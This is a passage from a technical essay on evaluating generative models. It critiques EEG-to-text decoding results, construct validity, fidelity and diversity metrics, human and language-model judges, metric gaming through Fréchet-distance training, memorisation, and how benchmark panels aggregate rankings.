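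The absolute scores are also very low. If a reference has ten content words, SemKey's recall of 2.71% means about one correct content word in every four outputs. Over seven runs, the standard deviation was only 0.15 points, so SemKey reliably beats the older model's 2.04%. But the older model's sentence wasn't chosen to maximise recall, and SemKey may do no better than a fixed output that was. For example, three fixed words that each occur in a tenth of such references would score 3%.

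One reference sentence in the paper gives Aldous Huxley's dates and says he was a British writer who emigrated to the United States. SemKey's output was a sentence about an invented American, "Nicola Carvinsky", who was a politician, actress, producer and writer. The name, dates and nationality are wrong. But "writer" is one of about ten nouns, verbs and adjectives in the reference, so the output's recall is about 10%, nearly four times SemKey's average. Another table pairs the same reference with a different SemKey output, about a business executive called Libby Ryan.

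In both cases SemKey identified the kind of sentence, a short biography with a date of birth, but it may recover little more than the topic. It predicted the topic correctly 83.5% of the time, and a rough calculation shows how well it could do at retrieval from that alone.

Suppose the two topics are equally common, and a decoder uses only its predicted topic, picking at random among the candidates that fit it. In two-way retrieval, the distractor shares the reference's topic half the time, and the decoder is then right 50% of the time. When the topics differ, it is right 83.5% of the time, so its overall accuracy is about 67%.

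In 24-way retrieval, about half of the 23 distractors share the reference's topic. The decoder therefore has a 1/12 chance on average of picking the right candidate when it predicts the topic correctly, and almost no chance when it doesn't. It predicts the topic correctly 83.5% of the time, so its retrieval accuracy is 0.835/12, or about 7%.

| Candidates | Chance | Topic alone | GLIM | SemKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
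| 2 | 50% | 67% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 42.5% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 17% | 21.9% | 29.6% |
| 24 | 4.2% | 7% | 10.7% | 16.2% |

Topic alone could explain about three-quarters of SemKey's advantage over chance in two-way retrieval. But the 24-way result is more than twice as high as the estimate for topic alone, so SemKey's outputs must contain some more specific information about the sentence.

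The topics probably aren't equally common. In Jo and colleagues' version of ZuCo, movie reviews made up only 456 of 1,799 test samples, or 25%. If the decoder is equally accurate on both topics, that mix lowers the two-way estimate to 63% and leaves the 24-way estimate at about 7%, so the conclusion still holds. But a decoder that always predicted "biography" would be right 75% of the time, which makes 83.5% less impressive than it looks next to the 50% chance level given by Wang and colleagues.

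The paper's 27 printed comparisons hint at what the extra information might be. Four of the references are about someone's marriage. SemKey's outputs mention a marriage in all four cases, though between the wrong people, while GLIM's do so in only one. This suggests that SemKey can sometimes recover the kind of fact a biography contains. The evidence is weak because the researchers chose the examples and because one SemKey output mentions a marriage when the reference is about an animated show.

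The extra information could come from something other than the way the brain processes language. Wang and colleagues padded short recordings to ten seconds, so the amount of padding could indicate how long a person took to read the sentence, and therefore its approximate length. They also gave the encoder labels for each recording's dataset and reader. The movie reviews are all in the first part of ZuCo, so for any recording from the second part, the dataset label alone identifies the topic. Replacing the embeddings with noise removes these clues along with the brain signal, so the noise test can't separate the two.

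SemKey's outputs also look more human in the diversity scores than in the printed examples. The entropy of their openings is 6.21 bits, close to the 6.35 bits for human text. But 14 of the 27 printed outputs begin with "During" or "Despite", and none of the references do.

The two entropies aren't fully comparable either. Human text scores only 89.85% on 24-way retrieval, probably because several people read each sentence, so a distractor is sometimes the same sentence as the reference. The human scores at all four sizes are consistent with about a 1 in 200 chance that any given distractor is a duplicate, which would mean the test set has roughly 200 different sentences. The opening entropy of 200 sentences can't exceed 7.6 bits, while that of SemKey's 2,227 outputs could reach 11.1.

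### A language model without any recording

Zhou and Liu's *EEGHyena2* tested a newer decoder in November 2026, using another demanding control. The decoder receives the beginning of the sentence, up to the first word the reader looked at, and uses the number of words the reader looked at to set the length of its output. As the control, Zhou and Liu gave the language model Llama-2 the same beginning and length limit, but no EEG.

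| Measure | EEGHyena2 | Llama-2 without EEG |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1, % | 21.4 | 20.8 |
| BLEU-4, % | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| ROUGE-1 F1, % | 23.3 | 21.0 |
| BERTScore, % | 81.5 | 82.7 |
| Content-word F1, whole sentence, % | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Content-word F1, after the given beginning, % | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The decoder appears to recover more content than Llama-2 if the score includes the opening words that both systems were given. Without those words, Llama-2 does slightly better, by 0.48 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.87). No system in the study recovered as much as 3% of the remaining content words. Zhou and Liu conclude that most of their decoder's extra word matches were function words or words from the given opening.

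They also tested how much information the EEG contains about single words. They used a classifier to distinguish content words from function words, scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.53 with the EEG from one word, and 0.64 with measures of eye movement. Averaging the EEG features over 64 words of the same class raised the score from 0.53 to 0.80. The brain's response to the two classes differs, but the difference is too faint to classify single words reliably.

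The same EEG features were much better at identifying the reader. A simple classifier picked the right person out of 30 with 90.5% accuracy, averaged over the readers. A decoder could therefore often infer which part of ZuCo an unlabelled recording came from and use that to predict the topic. A control system given only the reader's identity and the length of the recording would help measure how much these clues contribute.

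### Reading the same sentence many times

If the signal from one reading is so faint, repeated readings might help. Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested this in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (July 2026). They argue that EEG from the same person changes so much over time that a decoder needs several recordings of each sentence to learn what stays the same.

To build the COFETT dataset, researchers gave seven volunteers five days of meditation training and then an attention test, and selected the two with the best results. Over eight days, these two read short Chinese sentences word by word and then silently recalled them, while the researchers recorded their EEG. Each sentence appeared four times during the first four days. The last four days used a different set, with each sentence appearing 16 times.

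Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each person to predict a sentence's embedding from the EEG. They scored each model by the correlation between the predicted and real embeddings. Training and test data came from different sessions, but the test included sentences also used in training.

On ZuCo, real EEG and noise gave nearly the same correlations, which were 5.98% and 5.96% for Wang and Ji's design. On COFETT, the same design scored 14.92% with real EEG and 5.96% with noise. The best of the eight models reached 17.13%, against 6.51% with noise. When the researchers replaced the repetitions with new sentences, keeping the total recording time the same, Wang and Ji's design fell to 6.03%.

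The noise scores need checking, however. For all eight models, the noise correlations printed for COFETT and ZuCo are identical to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely in separate runs on English and Chinese sentences. If the COFETT column repeats the ZuCo results, the comparison has no proper baseline. A baseline matters here because the sentences that came up 16 times belong to only two subject categories, and even a constant prediction can correlate fairly well with sentences that are similar to one another.

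The result also depends on which score is used. Without teacher forcing, Wang and Ji's design had a BLEU-1 of 14.36% with repeated recordings and 14.18% with noise. The positive finding is therefore about embeddings, and there is no sign yet that the models produce better sentences. Yang and colleagues likewise conclude that COFETT tests whether representations of repeated sentences match across sessions, but doesn't establish that a system can generate new sentences.

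Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of recordings directly, using a measure of how strongly two signals share common components.

| Pair of recordings | Same sentence | Different sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, close in time | 21.74% | 21.48% |
| Same person, different days | 18.27% | 17.70% |
| Different people | 14.29% | 14.76% |

The EEG signals depended far more on who was recorded and when than on which sentence the person was recalling. Between different people, signals for the same sentence were even slightly less similar than signals for different sentences. Zhang and colleagues interpret the small differences within one person as evidence that EEG contains decodable language. That is possible, but results from two selected participants only weakly support a claim about people in general.

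They extend the trend in their results to estimate that a decoder would need about 700 repetitions of each sentence to approach the quality of machine translation. This extrapolates very far from 16 repetitions and assumes each further repetition helps as much as the earlier ones did. In the second half of the study, each of 252 sentences came up once per session, with four sessions a day. At that rate, 700 repetitions would take 175 days, for a set of sentences the decoder was already trained on.

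## What shows that a metric measures what it claims to

SemKey beat the other decoders on content recall, retrieval and the Fréchet distance, but this matters only if those scores track how much of a sentence's meaning a decoder recovers. Psychologists have the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality, because they can't check the scores by observing these attributes directly.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call an attribute of this kind a construct. They imagine a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs no further interpretation, but someone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. If X measures proneness to anxiety, it should also correlate with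 other signs of anxiety, such as friends' ratings of how tense a student is, whereas if it measures ambition, it should correlate with things like career aims. The evidence for construct validity is the whole pattern of results.

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two main threats to construct validity. A test can leave out part of what it should measure, as content recall leaves out negation and who did what to whom. Its score can also be affected by something irrelevant, such as clues in the format that make the test too easy for some people. Teacher forcing is an extreme case of this second threat, because the decoder receives most of the answer.

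A vague concept makes both threats hard to spot. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting measurements. In *NoveltyBench*, the broad concept is variety, the definition is the rule that two answers differ if a user would benefit from seeing both, the instrument is the trained classifier, and the measurements are each model's counts of different answers. People who know nothing about classifiers can still object to the definition. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the broad concept to the instrument, which makes it hard to know what they have measured.

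### Kinds of evidence

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply these ideas to computer systems and treat validity as a matter of degree. Five of the kinds of evidence they discuss are especially useful here.

Content evidence concerns whether a score includes everything that belongs to the concept and nothing else. By this standard, content recall is a poor measure of whether a decoder recovers meaning. No experiment is needed to show this, because the formula ignores word order. The formula is well suited to the narrower claim that the decoder recovers topic words.

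Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same thing. For example, the Fréchet distance and MS-Jaccard both ranked an ordinary language model above RankGAN, and they are unlikely to share a fault because only the Fréchet distance depends on an encoder. Agreement between MAUVE and the Fréchet distance is weaker evidence when both use the same encoder, because neither can detect an error that the encoder doesn't represent. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can create a false sense of security. In their example, different scores for predicting whether defendants will reoffend would probably agree with one another, but they all count arrests instead of crimes.

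Discriminant evidence shows that a score isn't measuring something else. Distinct-1 fails here because it also measures length.

Criterion evidence is a correlation between a metric and an outcome people care about. In the experiment with seven maths datasets, for example, the diversity score correlated strongly with the trained model's accuracy. That might be enough for someone choosing among datasets made in the same way, but it is weaker evidence that the score measures diversity in general.

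The consequences of using a score can also be evidence about its validity. Suppose a company drops a chatbot because of its low Distinct-1. If the chatbot is repetitive, the score was right, and any harm to users comes from the company's policy. If the score is low only because the chatbot writes longer replies, the harm comes from a fault in the measurement. Messick makes this distinction so that unwelcome consequences alone don't make a score invalid.

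### Testing metrics on artificial data

Cronbach and Meehl also recommend comparing groups that should differ. On a scale of attitudes to the church, churchgoers and other people should have different average scores, but the two groups' scores should overlap somewhat because attendance isn't the same as attitude. Researchers who study generative models can construct collections whose differences they know exactly.

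In *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) argue that a metric should have a clear purpose, few settings to choose, a modest need for real data, clear upper and lower bounds, and a reasonable running time. Its score also shouldn't change with things that don't affect quality, such as a switch from metres to feet. They tested six pairs of metrics, each with one metric for fidelity and one for coverage, which they call diversity. The pairs include nearest-neighbour precision and recall, and density and coverage.

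The tests used 15 simple set-ups, such as two bell-shaped clouds of points moving past each other. A program applied fixed criteria to decide whether each metric passed. For the two clouds, the score had to rise by at least 0.2 as they came together and fall by at least 0.2 as they separated. A stricter criterion required the score to be within 0.05 of 1 when the clouds coincided and within 0.05 of 0 at the extremes. Out of 30 verdicts per metric, Density had 18 passes and the other eleven metrics had between 9 and 13.

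Every metric failed a check that used two clouds of points. The clouds barely overlap in one dimension, where their means are 6 standard deviations apart, but have the same distribution in up to 1,000 other dimensions. All the scores should be near zero, but they are higher because a point's nearest neighbours often come from the other cloud. With 1,000 shared dimensions, the squared distance between two random points averages 2,002 within a cloud and 2,038 between clouds, and this difference of 36 is smaller than the typical random variation of about 90.

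Räisä and colleagues didn't test the Fréchet distance, because it doesn't separate fidelity from coverage. With unlimited data it would pass a version of this check, since the squared distance would be 36 regardless of the number of identical dimensions. But with the 1,000 points per cloud used here, chance errors in the covariances would add far more than 36 to it.

All six diversity metrics also failed a check called "mode collapse". In this check, the real data form two clusters, and the generated data form one wide cluster that covers both and the gap between them. Arguably, coverage should either stay high, because the generated points still reach both real clusters, or fall, because few of them land where real points are common. Räisä and colleagues accepted either result, provided it was consistent across 1, 8 and 64 dimensions.

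Despite this result, the metrics may still detect mode collapse in the usual sense, where a generator leaves out kinds of output. Three other checks tested this by removing clusters or making them rarer. Probabilistic recall, which estimates how likely each real item is to fall within the generator's range, met the basic criteria on all three, and coverage met them on two.

Räisä and colleagues advise against using any of these metrics to decide whether a model is good in absolute terms. In some high-dimensional checks, density rose to about 200, although identical collections score about 1. For comparing models, they recommend testing how dataset size affects the result and choosing metrics according to the faults that matter, for example avoiding nearest-neighbour precision and recall if outliers are a concern. If several metrics remain suitable, they suggest computing all of them to see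 whether the conclusions agree.

Räisä and colleagues accept that a metric can be useful without passing every check. They argue that users still have to know which faults it has, because a real dataset may contain several of the difficult conditions at once, and any one of them could make the score uninformative. This is a good argument for checking metrics before using them, but the number of failures also depends on how strict the criteria are. In the check that compared continuous numbers with rounded ones, for instance, most failures occurred only when the rounding was very fine.

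Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, tried to make absolute scores meaningful. In one example, with k set to 2, two good generated items each lie inside three real balls and a bad item lies inside none. Ordinary density is (1.5 + 1.5 + 0)/3 = 1, a perfect score despite the bad item. Capping each item's contribution at 1 gives 2/3, the share of good items. Salvy and colleagues also calibrate the scores so that replacing a tenth of a perfect sample with bad items lowers them by about a tenth. They report that the new metrics do well on the checks from Räisä and colleagues. But interpreting the score as the share of good items assumes that bad items lie far from all real ones, and a subtly wrong item might not.

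### People as judges

Researchers usually treat human judgment as the standard that metrics must match. Cronbach and Meehl warn that the standard may be no more valid than the test. In their example, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. A test that disagreed with this rating wouldn't necessarily be wrong. A measure can also replace the judgment that first supported it. People accepted thermometers partly because the readings agreed with how hot things felt, but they now trust the thermometer over touch when the two disagree.

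The most serious weakness of human ratings of generated text and images is that people who see one output at a time can't notice missing variety. Showing them small sets helps only when repetition is severe. If a generator picks at random from 1,000 faces, a rater who sees ten of its outputs has a 4% chance of seeing a repeat. With 40 outputs, the chance is about 55%, but the rater may have to remember every face to notice it.

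HUSE, a 2019 score from Hashimoto and colleagues, measures both quality and diversity by combining human ratings with the model's own probabilities. A simple classifier uses a sentence's average rating and length-adjusted log-probability to predict whether a person or the model wrote it, and HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate. Repeating the process with the ratings alone gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. The diversity score is 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q.

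Suppose a chatbot has only ten stock replies, all of them natural. People rate them as highly as human replies, so a classifier using only the ratings to tell the two apart is wrong half the time, and HUSE-Q is 1. But the chatbot gives each stock reply a probability of about 1/10, and almost every human reply a probability near zero. A classifier using both the rating and the probability is almost always right, so HUSE and the diversity score are both close to 0.

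In 2023, Stein and colleagues compared image metrics with human evaluations and found that no existing metric correlated strongly with human judgments. They recommended replacing the Inception encoder with DINOv2. People judged how realistic the images looked, so a weak correlation doesn't by itself show that a metric is bad at measuring variety. But it undermines the common practice of treating a better FID as proof of better-looking images.

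Since then, researchers have adopted DINOv2 more widely, but the mismatch between FID and human judgment has become more obvious. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for real photographs from ImageNet's held-out validation set. The paper's generator, pMF-H, got a better score of 0.77, yet people who compared its images with real photographs preferred the real ones more often.

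Yang and colleagues propose a score that uses six encoders. For each encoder, they divide the generator's Fréchet distance from the training set by the validation photographs' distance, then average the six ratios. The validation photographs score 1 by definition, and the generator pMF-H scored 1.89, so the score ranks the photographs higher, as people do. This agreement is encouraging, but a few comparisons can't establish how well the score tracks human judgment across many generators.

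### Language models as judges

Many evaluators now use a language model to rate outputs, which is cheaper than using human raters. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same ideas about validity to these models and adds reliability, or how stable their scores are over time.

*Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, October 2026) compared 32 metrics with human ratings in ten languages. The metrics included language-model judges, embedding similarities and simple comparisons of characters or words. The task was to rewrite one text in the style of another. Three people rated each result for style, factual accuracy, usability and "leakage", meaning content wrongly carried over from the style example.

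Language-model judges looked better by ordinary correlation. On style, Gemma4-31B's scores had a correlation of 0.38 with human ratings, compared with 0.07 for LaBSE embedding similarity. But some judges did about as badly as LaBSE, including Claude Opus 4.8 (0.10) and GPT-5.5 (0.07).

Jangra and de Wynter then trained a separate program for each metric to predict human ratings from its scores in each language, and tested the predictions on new texts. They measured quality as

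quality = (E₀ − Eₘ) / (E₀ − Eₕ)

where Eₘ is the average error of these predictions, E₀ is the error from always predicting the average rating, and Eₕ is the error of one person's ratings as predictions of the other two people's consensus. If the errors are 0.8, 1.0 and 0.5, the quality is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the metric closes 40% of the gap between a constant guess and a human rater.

By this measure, LaBSE and a count of copied text were the best single metrics for style, at about 0.43, ahead of every language-model judge. LaBSE's low correlation had been misleading. Its scores rose with human style ratings in most languages but fell sharply as those ratings rose in Frisian and Japanese, so the positive and negative correlations partly cancelled out. A combination of all the metrics reached 0.78.

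These results show that simple scores contain useful information about style, but not that anyone can use them without human ratings. A score that indicates better style in one language and worse style in another needs calibration in each. The count of copied text also had a correlation of 0.55 with leakage, which is a problem for discriminant validity. Because the count helps predict both style and leakage, it can't be a measure of style alone.

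The results also depend on how well the human raters agree. On usability in Japanese, one of the three raters often disagreed with the other two, which made the human standard easy to beat. Quality was therefore above 1, which would normally mean that the metrics did better than a person.

### When the metric becomes the target

Evidence that a metric works usually comes from systems that weren't trained to optimise it, and that evidence may not hold for systems that are. For years, developers could use FID to choose between image generators but couldn't practically train a generator to reduce it directly, because a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images and a training step normally uses about a thousand at most.

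In April 2026, Yang and colleagues solved this problem by estimating the mean and covariance from a running record of recent images, while using only the newest images to adjust the generator. The table shows the results of training one generator, pMF-B, with different encoders. The last three columns show scores divided by the score of real validation photographs, and lower is better throughout.

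| Encoders used in training | FID | DINOv2 | CLIP | Six encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 10.13 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 7.52 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 4.27 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.65 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training with Inception gave the best FID but only slightly better results on the other encoders. Training with SigLIP made FID more than twice as bad, yet Yang and colleagues found that objects in the images had better structure. A developer who chose between these two generators by FID would therefore have kept the one that produced less well-structured objects.

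The six-encoder score isn't fully independent of the training either, because the last training method uses three of its encoders. But that method also cut the ratios for the other three by more than half, including CLIP, which none of these generators trained on, so the improvement extended beyond the scores it targeted.

Results for another family of generators, JiT, are more worrying. Training with Inception improved JiT-B's FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but worsened its six-encoder score from 15.65 to 22.48. Part of this may be because the original generator needed many steps to produce an image and the trained version used one.

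Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, avoid this complication by comparing two stages of the same training run. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, the one-step JiT-B's Fréchet distance improved by 29.4% when computed with Inception but worsened by 8.5% when computed with CLIP. They call this "Fréchet hacking". They also left a generator unchanged and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to all its images. The pattern they found improved FID from 3.31 to 2.56 but made the images visibly worse.

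As a remedy, Gao and colleagues train an additional encoder to find differences between real and generated images while the generator learns to remove them, much as in a GAN. The encoder could increase the distance without finding new differences by scaling up its embeddings, since doubling every embedding quadruples the squared Fréchet distance. They prevent this by rescaling the embeddings so that the real images always have a standard spread. The method improved the six-encoder score by 38% for one generator and 32% for another.

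*Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy* (2026) adapts this kind of training to generators that build an image piece by piece, and *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) applies it to medical images. When a model is trained this way, a low Fréchet distance measured with the training encoder is mainly evidence that the training worked. Checking whether the images improved requires encoders or human judges that had no role in the training.

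### Copies of the training data

A generator can also score well by memorising its training examples, because FID doesn't penalise copying. A program that stored ImageNet's training set and returned 50,000 random photographs from it would have an FID of about 0.85, which Vashist and colleagues measured for such a sample. That is better than the 1.68 that Yang and colleagues report for validation photographs. The gap may partly reflect small differences between the two sets or the papers' methods, since a fresh sample from exactly the same source as the training set should also score about 0.85.

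A very low FID doesn't prove that a generator has copied real images. In Yang and colleagues' study, the extra training used only the mean and covariance of the real embeddings, so the generator saw no real images at that stage. FID therefore can't distinguish a generator that has learned the distribution from one that has memorised examples or only matched these statistics.

Most of the other scores also fail to detect copying. A generator that only copies training photographs has perfect precision against the training set, because each copy lies at the centre of its original's ball. Copies of varied human texts are as diverse as human writing, and a model that has memorised the test answers has perfect content recall. Log-likelihood on new text is an exception, because a model that can only copy gives new text a probability of zero. Stein and colleagues found that no existing metric could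 reliably separate memorisation from other faults.

Evaluators who want to measure memorisation first have to define it. Wallach and colleagues point out that people disagree about whether 30 or 50 copied tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to count, and whether a translation of a training text is a copy. Some definitions include anything the system reproduces in any use, while others include only what an attacker could extract efficiently. The right definition may differ between a copyright dispute and a privacy audit.

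One simple test for memorisation compares a generator's outputs with its training set and with an equally large set of real examples held out from training. If the generator has learned the distribution without memorising examples, about half its outputs should have their nearest real neighbour in the training set. With 1,000 independent outputs, chance would rarely move that share by more than three percentage points, so 70% would be strong evidence of memorisation. But if only 5% of the outputs were copies, the expected share would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 52.5%, which the test could easily miss. Fifty copied medical records would still be a serious breach of privacy, so an evaluator also has to inspect the outputs closest to individual training examples.

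## When a panel of metrics is justified, and how it can mislead

A panel is a set of metrics that an evaluator reports together, choosing each to detect a failure the others miss. The case for using one rests on three premises:

1. The claim about the system has several parts.
2. Each metric misses some failure that would make the claim false.
3. The chosen metrics miss different failures.

If these are true, a system that passes every metric gives better support for the claim than a system that passes only one.

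### Testing the argument

Claims about text generators usually have several parts. In *The GEM Benchmark*, Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues (2021) want generated text to be fluent and faithful to its input, and often want repeated requests to produce different outputs, though they note that these aims can conflict. But some claims have only one part. For example, someone who uses a language model to compress files cares about file size, which log-likelihood measures directly, so a diversity score would add nothing.

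Content recall misses swapped roles, Distinct-n misses nonsense, and the Fréchet distance misses outputs attached to the wrong inputs. Although each metric misses a different kind of failure, a panel of all three can still miss some. The set of outputs that included "The patient treated the doctor" had perfect scores on all three.

The premise most likely to be false is that the metrics miss different failures, because metrics with different names can share a component, such as an encoder. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) presents a panel called HEIM, which measures image quality with FID and the Inception score, both of which use the Inception network. HEIM also includes CLIPScore, which uses a network called CLIP to measure how well an image matches a text. HEIM uses CLIPScore to assess alignment with the prompt, knowledge and reasoning,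 and uses changes in CLIPScore to help assess fairness, robustness and performance in other languages. If CLIP can't tell two cats from three, the CLIPScore results for all six aspects miss the same error. HEIM reduces this risk by adding human ratings and an object detector.

Metrics can also share references. In their 2023 survey, Gehrmann and colleagues describe table-to-text datasets whose references contain facts that aren't in the tables. A system that invents similar facts then scores higher on both BLEU and ROUGE.

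Metrics that share a rule for matching words are also less independent of each other. HELM, a panel for language models, includes four accuracy scores that differ only in how much extra text or variation in format they allow. Even an embedding score may be less independent of these than it looks. Kaster and others, cited by Gehrmann and colleagues, found that scores based on BERT are sensitive to word overlap and can be high for sentences that share words but not meaning.

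Passing several metrics is stronger evidence of quality when the metrics err independently. If good systems pass any given metric 90% of the time and bad ones 20%, passing one metric multiplies the odds that a system is good by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Passing three multiplies the odds by 4.5³, or about 91, if their errors are independent, but still by only 4.5 if the metrics always agree because they share an encoder.

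An extra metric can weaken the evidence. If an evaluator treats a high Distinct-1 as a pass, incoherent systems might pass 80% of the time and good ones 50%. A pass would then multiply the odds that a system is good by 0.625. The argument for a panel therefore also requires that good systems pass each metric more often than bad ones.

Two metrics can correlate strongly across models without either being redundant. HELM measures robustness and fairness as accuracy after changes to the input, such as added typos for robustness and a switch of dialect for fairness. Both scores correlate strongly with ordinary accuracy across models. But on a set of questions about stories, the model with the third-best accuracy fell from 72.6% to 38.9% after the robustness changes, which an evaluator would have missed without the robustness score.

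### Panels in use

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models on seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They applied all seven to 16 core tasks where possible, covering 98 of the 112 pairings of task and metric. Earlier benchmarks mostly reported accuracy and measured qualities such as toxicity on separate datasets, so nobody could see the trade-offs on a single task.

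HELM combines results across tasks with a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model beats another. It doesn't combine the seven kinds of metric into an overall score. Liang and colleagues doubt that any formula could reflect everyone's values and circumstances.

HEIM applies the same approach to 26 image generators, with 25 metrics for 12 aspects, including originality and aesthetics. It gives each model a win rate for each aspect and no overall score. DALL-E 2 had a win rate of 0.97 for alignment with the prompt but 0.10 for avoiding gender bias, while minDALL-E had 0.15 and 1.00 respectively. A high win rate doesn't mean that a model performs well. DALL-E 2 had a perfect win rate for image quality, but when people rated how much images looked like photographs, no model averaged more than 3 out of 5, compared with 4.48 for real photographs.

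GEM, the text-generation benchmark from Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues, began with 11 datasets in 18 languages. Its designers feared that a single-score leaderboard would encourage developers to optimise that score blindly, so they planned to give detailed results from both automatic metrics and human evaluation. According to *BEAMetrics* (2021), GEM supplies standard code for BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and other metrics, and encourages human evaluation because there was no way to assess how far the metrics could be trusted.

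Several later benchmarks combine their results. VHELM extends HELM to models that also take images as input. It scores each model by its win rate against GPT-4V, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). By 2025 the embedding benchmark MTEB was using the Borda count, which gives points for each rank and ranks models in the same order as an average win rate.

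In their 2026 survey of data written by language models, Zhang and colleagues propose a panel covering validity, fidelity, diversity and utility, plus concerns such as privacy and safety. They use it to audit published work, marking each dimension as measured, partly measured or absent, without adding up the marks. Oliva and colleagues recommend combining complementary metrics chosen for the task, but they also cite a study of generated code that tried many combinations and found none satisfactory.

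### How an average brings back the single score

Suppose system A scores 0.6 on content recall and 0.5 on diversity, while system B scores 0.5 and 0.7. To put the metrics on a common scale, an evaluator gives the best system on each metric a 1 and the worst a 0, scales any others proportionally between them, and averages each system's results. A gets 1 for recall and 0 for diversity, B gets 0 and 1, and they tie at 0.5.

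Adding a third system, C, with a recall of 0.1 and a diversity of 0.6 puts B first. A still has the best recall and the worst diversity, so its average stays at 0.5. B's recall is now four-fifths of the way from worst to best, and its diversity is still the best, so its average is (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9. If C instead has a recall of 0.55 and a diversity of 0.1, A comes first. A's diversity is then two-thirds of the way from worst to best, so its average is 0.83, while B's stays at 0.5.

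Adding C changes the result, even though A and B stay the same, because the range of scores on each metric implicitly sets that metric's weight. With only A and B, a gain of 0.1 in recall is worth as much as a gain of 0.2 in diversity. The first version of C widens the range of recall, so the same gain in recall is worth only 0.04 in diversity. The second version widens the range of diversity, so the gain in recall is worth 0.6. A company could exploit this by entering a weak system to help its main one.

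Using ranks instead of scores doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks:

| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after a fourth enters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Before model 4 is added, models 1 and 2 tie with 10 head-to-head wins each. Model 4 loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but to model 1 on only six, so adding it puts model 2 ahead by 19 wins to 16. (The paper prints 17 instead of 16, an error that doesn't affect the order.) Yet model 1 still beats model 2 on six of the nine tasks.

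If we rank each pair of models by which one wins a majority of tasks, model 4 cannot affect the order of models 1 and 2, but the rankings can form a cycle. Here model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five, so there is no best model.

Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result about voting, shows that rules that use only rankings cannot avoid this trouble. With three or more systems, no such rule can do all of the following for every possible set of rankings: produce a consistent order, put system A above system B when every metric does, prevent any single metric from deciding the whole order, and make the order of A and B depend only on how the metrics rank those two.

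Zhang and Hardt also measured how much the rankings on real benchmarks can change. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but keeps their order, which in effect gives the task less weight. The most disruptive changes they found reversed the order of 54% of pairs of models on OpenLLM, whose tasks rank models very differently, and 12% on SuperGLUE, whose tasks mostly rank them alike. These are worst cases, since the changes could leave as little as about 1% of a task's answers intact. But the more a benchmark's tasks differed in how they ranked models, the more its overall ranking could change, with a correlation of 0.96.

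Metrics that miss different failures will often rank systems differently, so a panel that better meets the third premise is likely to produce a less stable overall ranking.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern by treating metrics as voters. It used HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Majority voting always gave a consistent order when the metrics were three accuracy scores, but did so in 81% of cases when they were one accuracy score, running time and output length.

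They found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they were searching for cycles. In their main test, 94% of all the combinations of models and metrics had none. Some cycles also depend on trivial differences. In formal logic, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 by two metrics to one because it was 0.08 seconds faster and its answers were 0.17 bytes shorter. GPT-4 was more accurate, at 65% against 40%, but accuracy counted as only one vote.

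### Rules for choosing a system

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Dominance needs no weights, and adding a third system doesn't change it. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) compares optimisation algorithms in a related way, with an order that leaves some pairs unranked. But the more metrics there are, the less often one system dominates another. If metrics ranked systems independently, one of two systems would dominate the other half the time with two metrics, but only one time in 64 with seven. A badly chosen metric can also stop a good system from dominating a useless one. If higher Distinct-1 always counts as better, even a perfect system doesn't dominate one that outputs random words, because the random words score higher on that metric.

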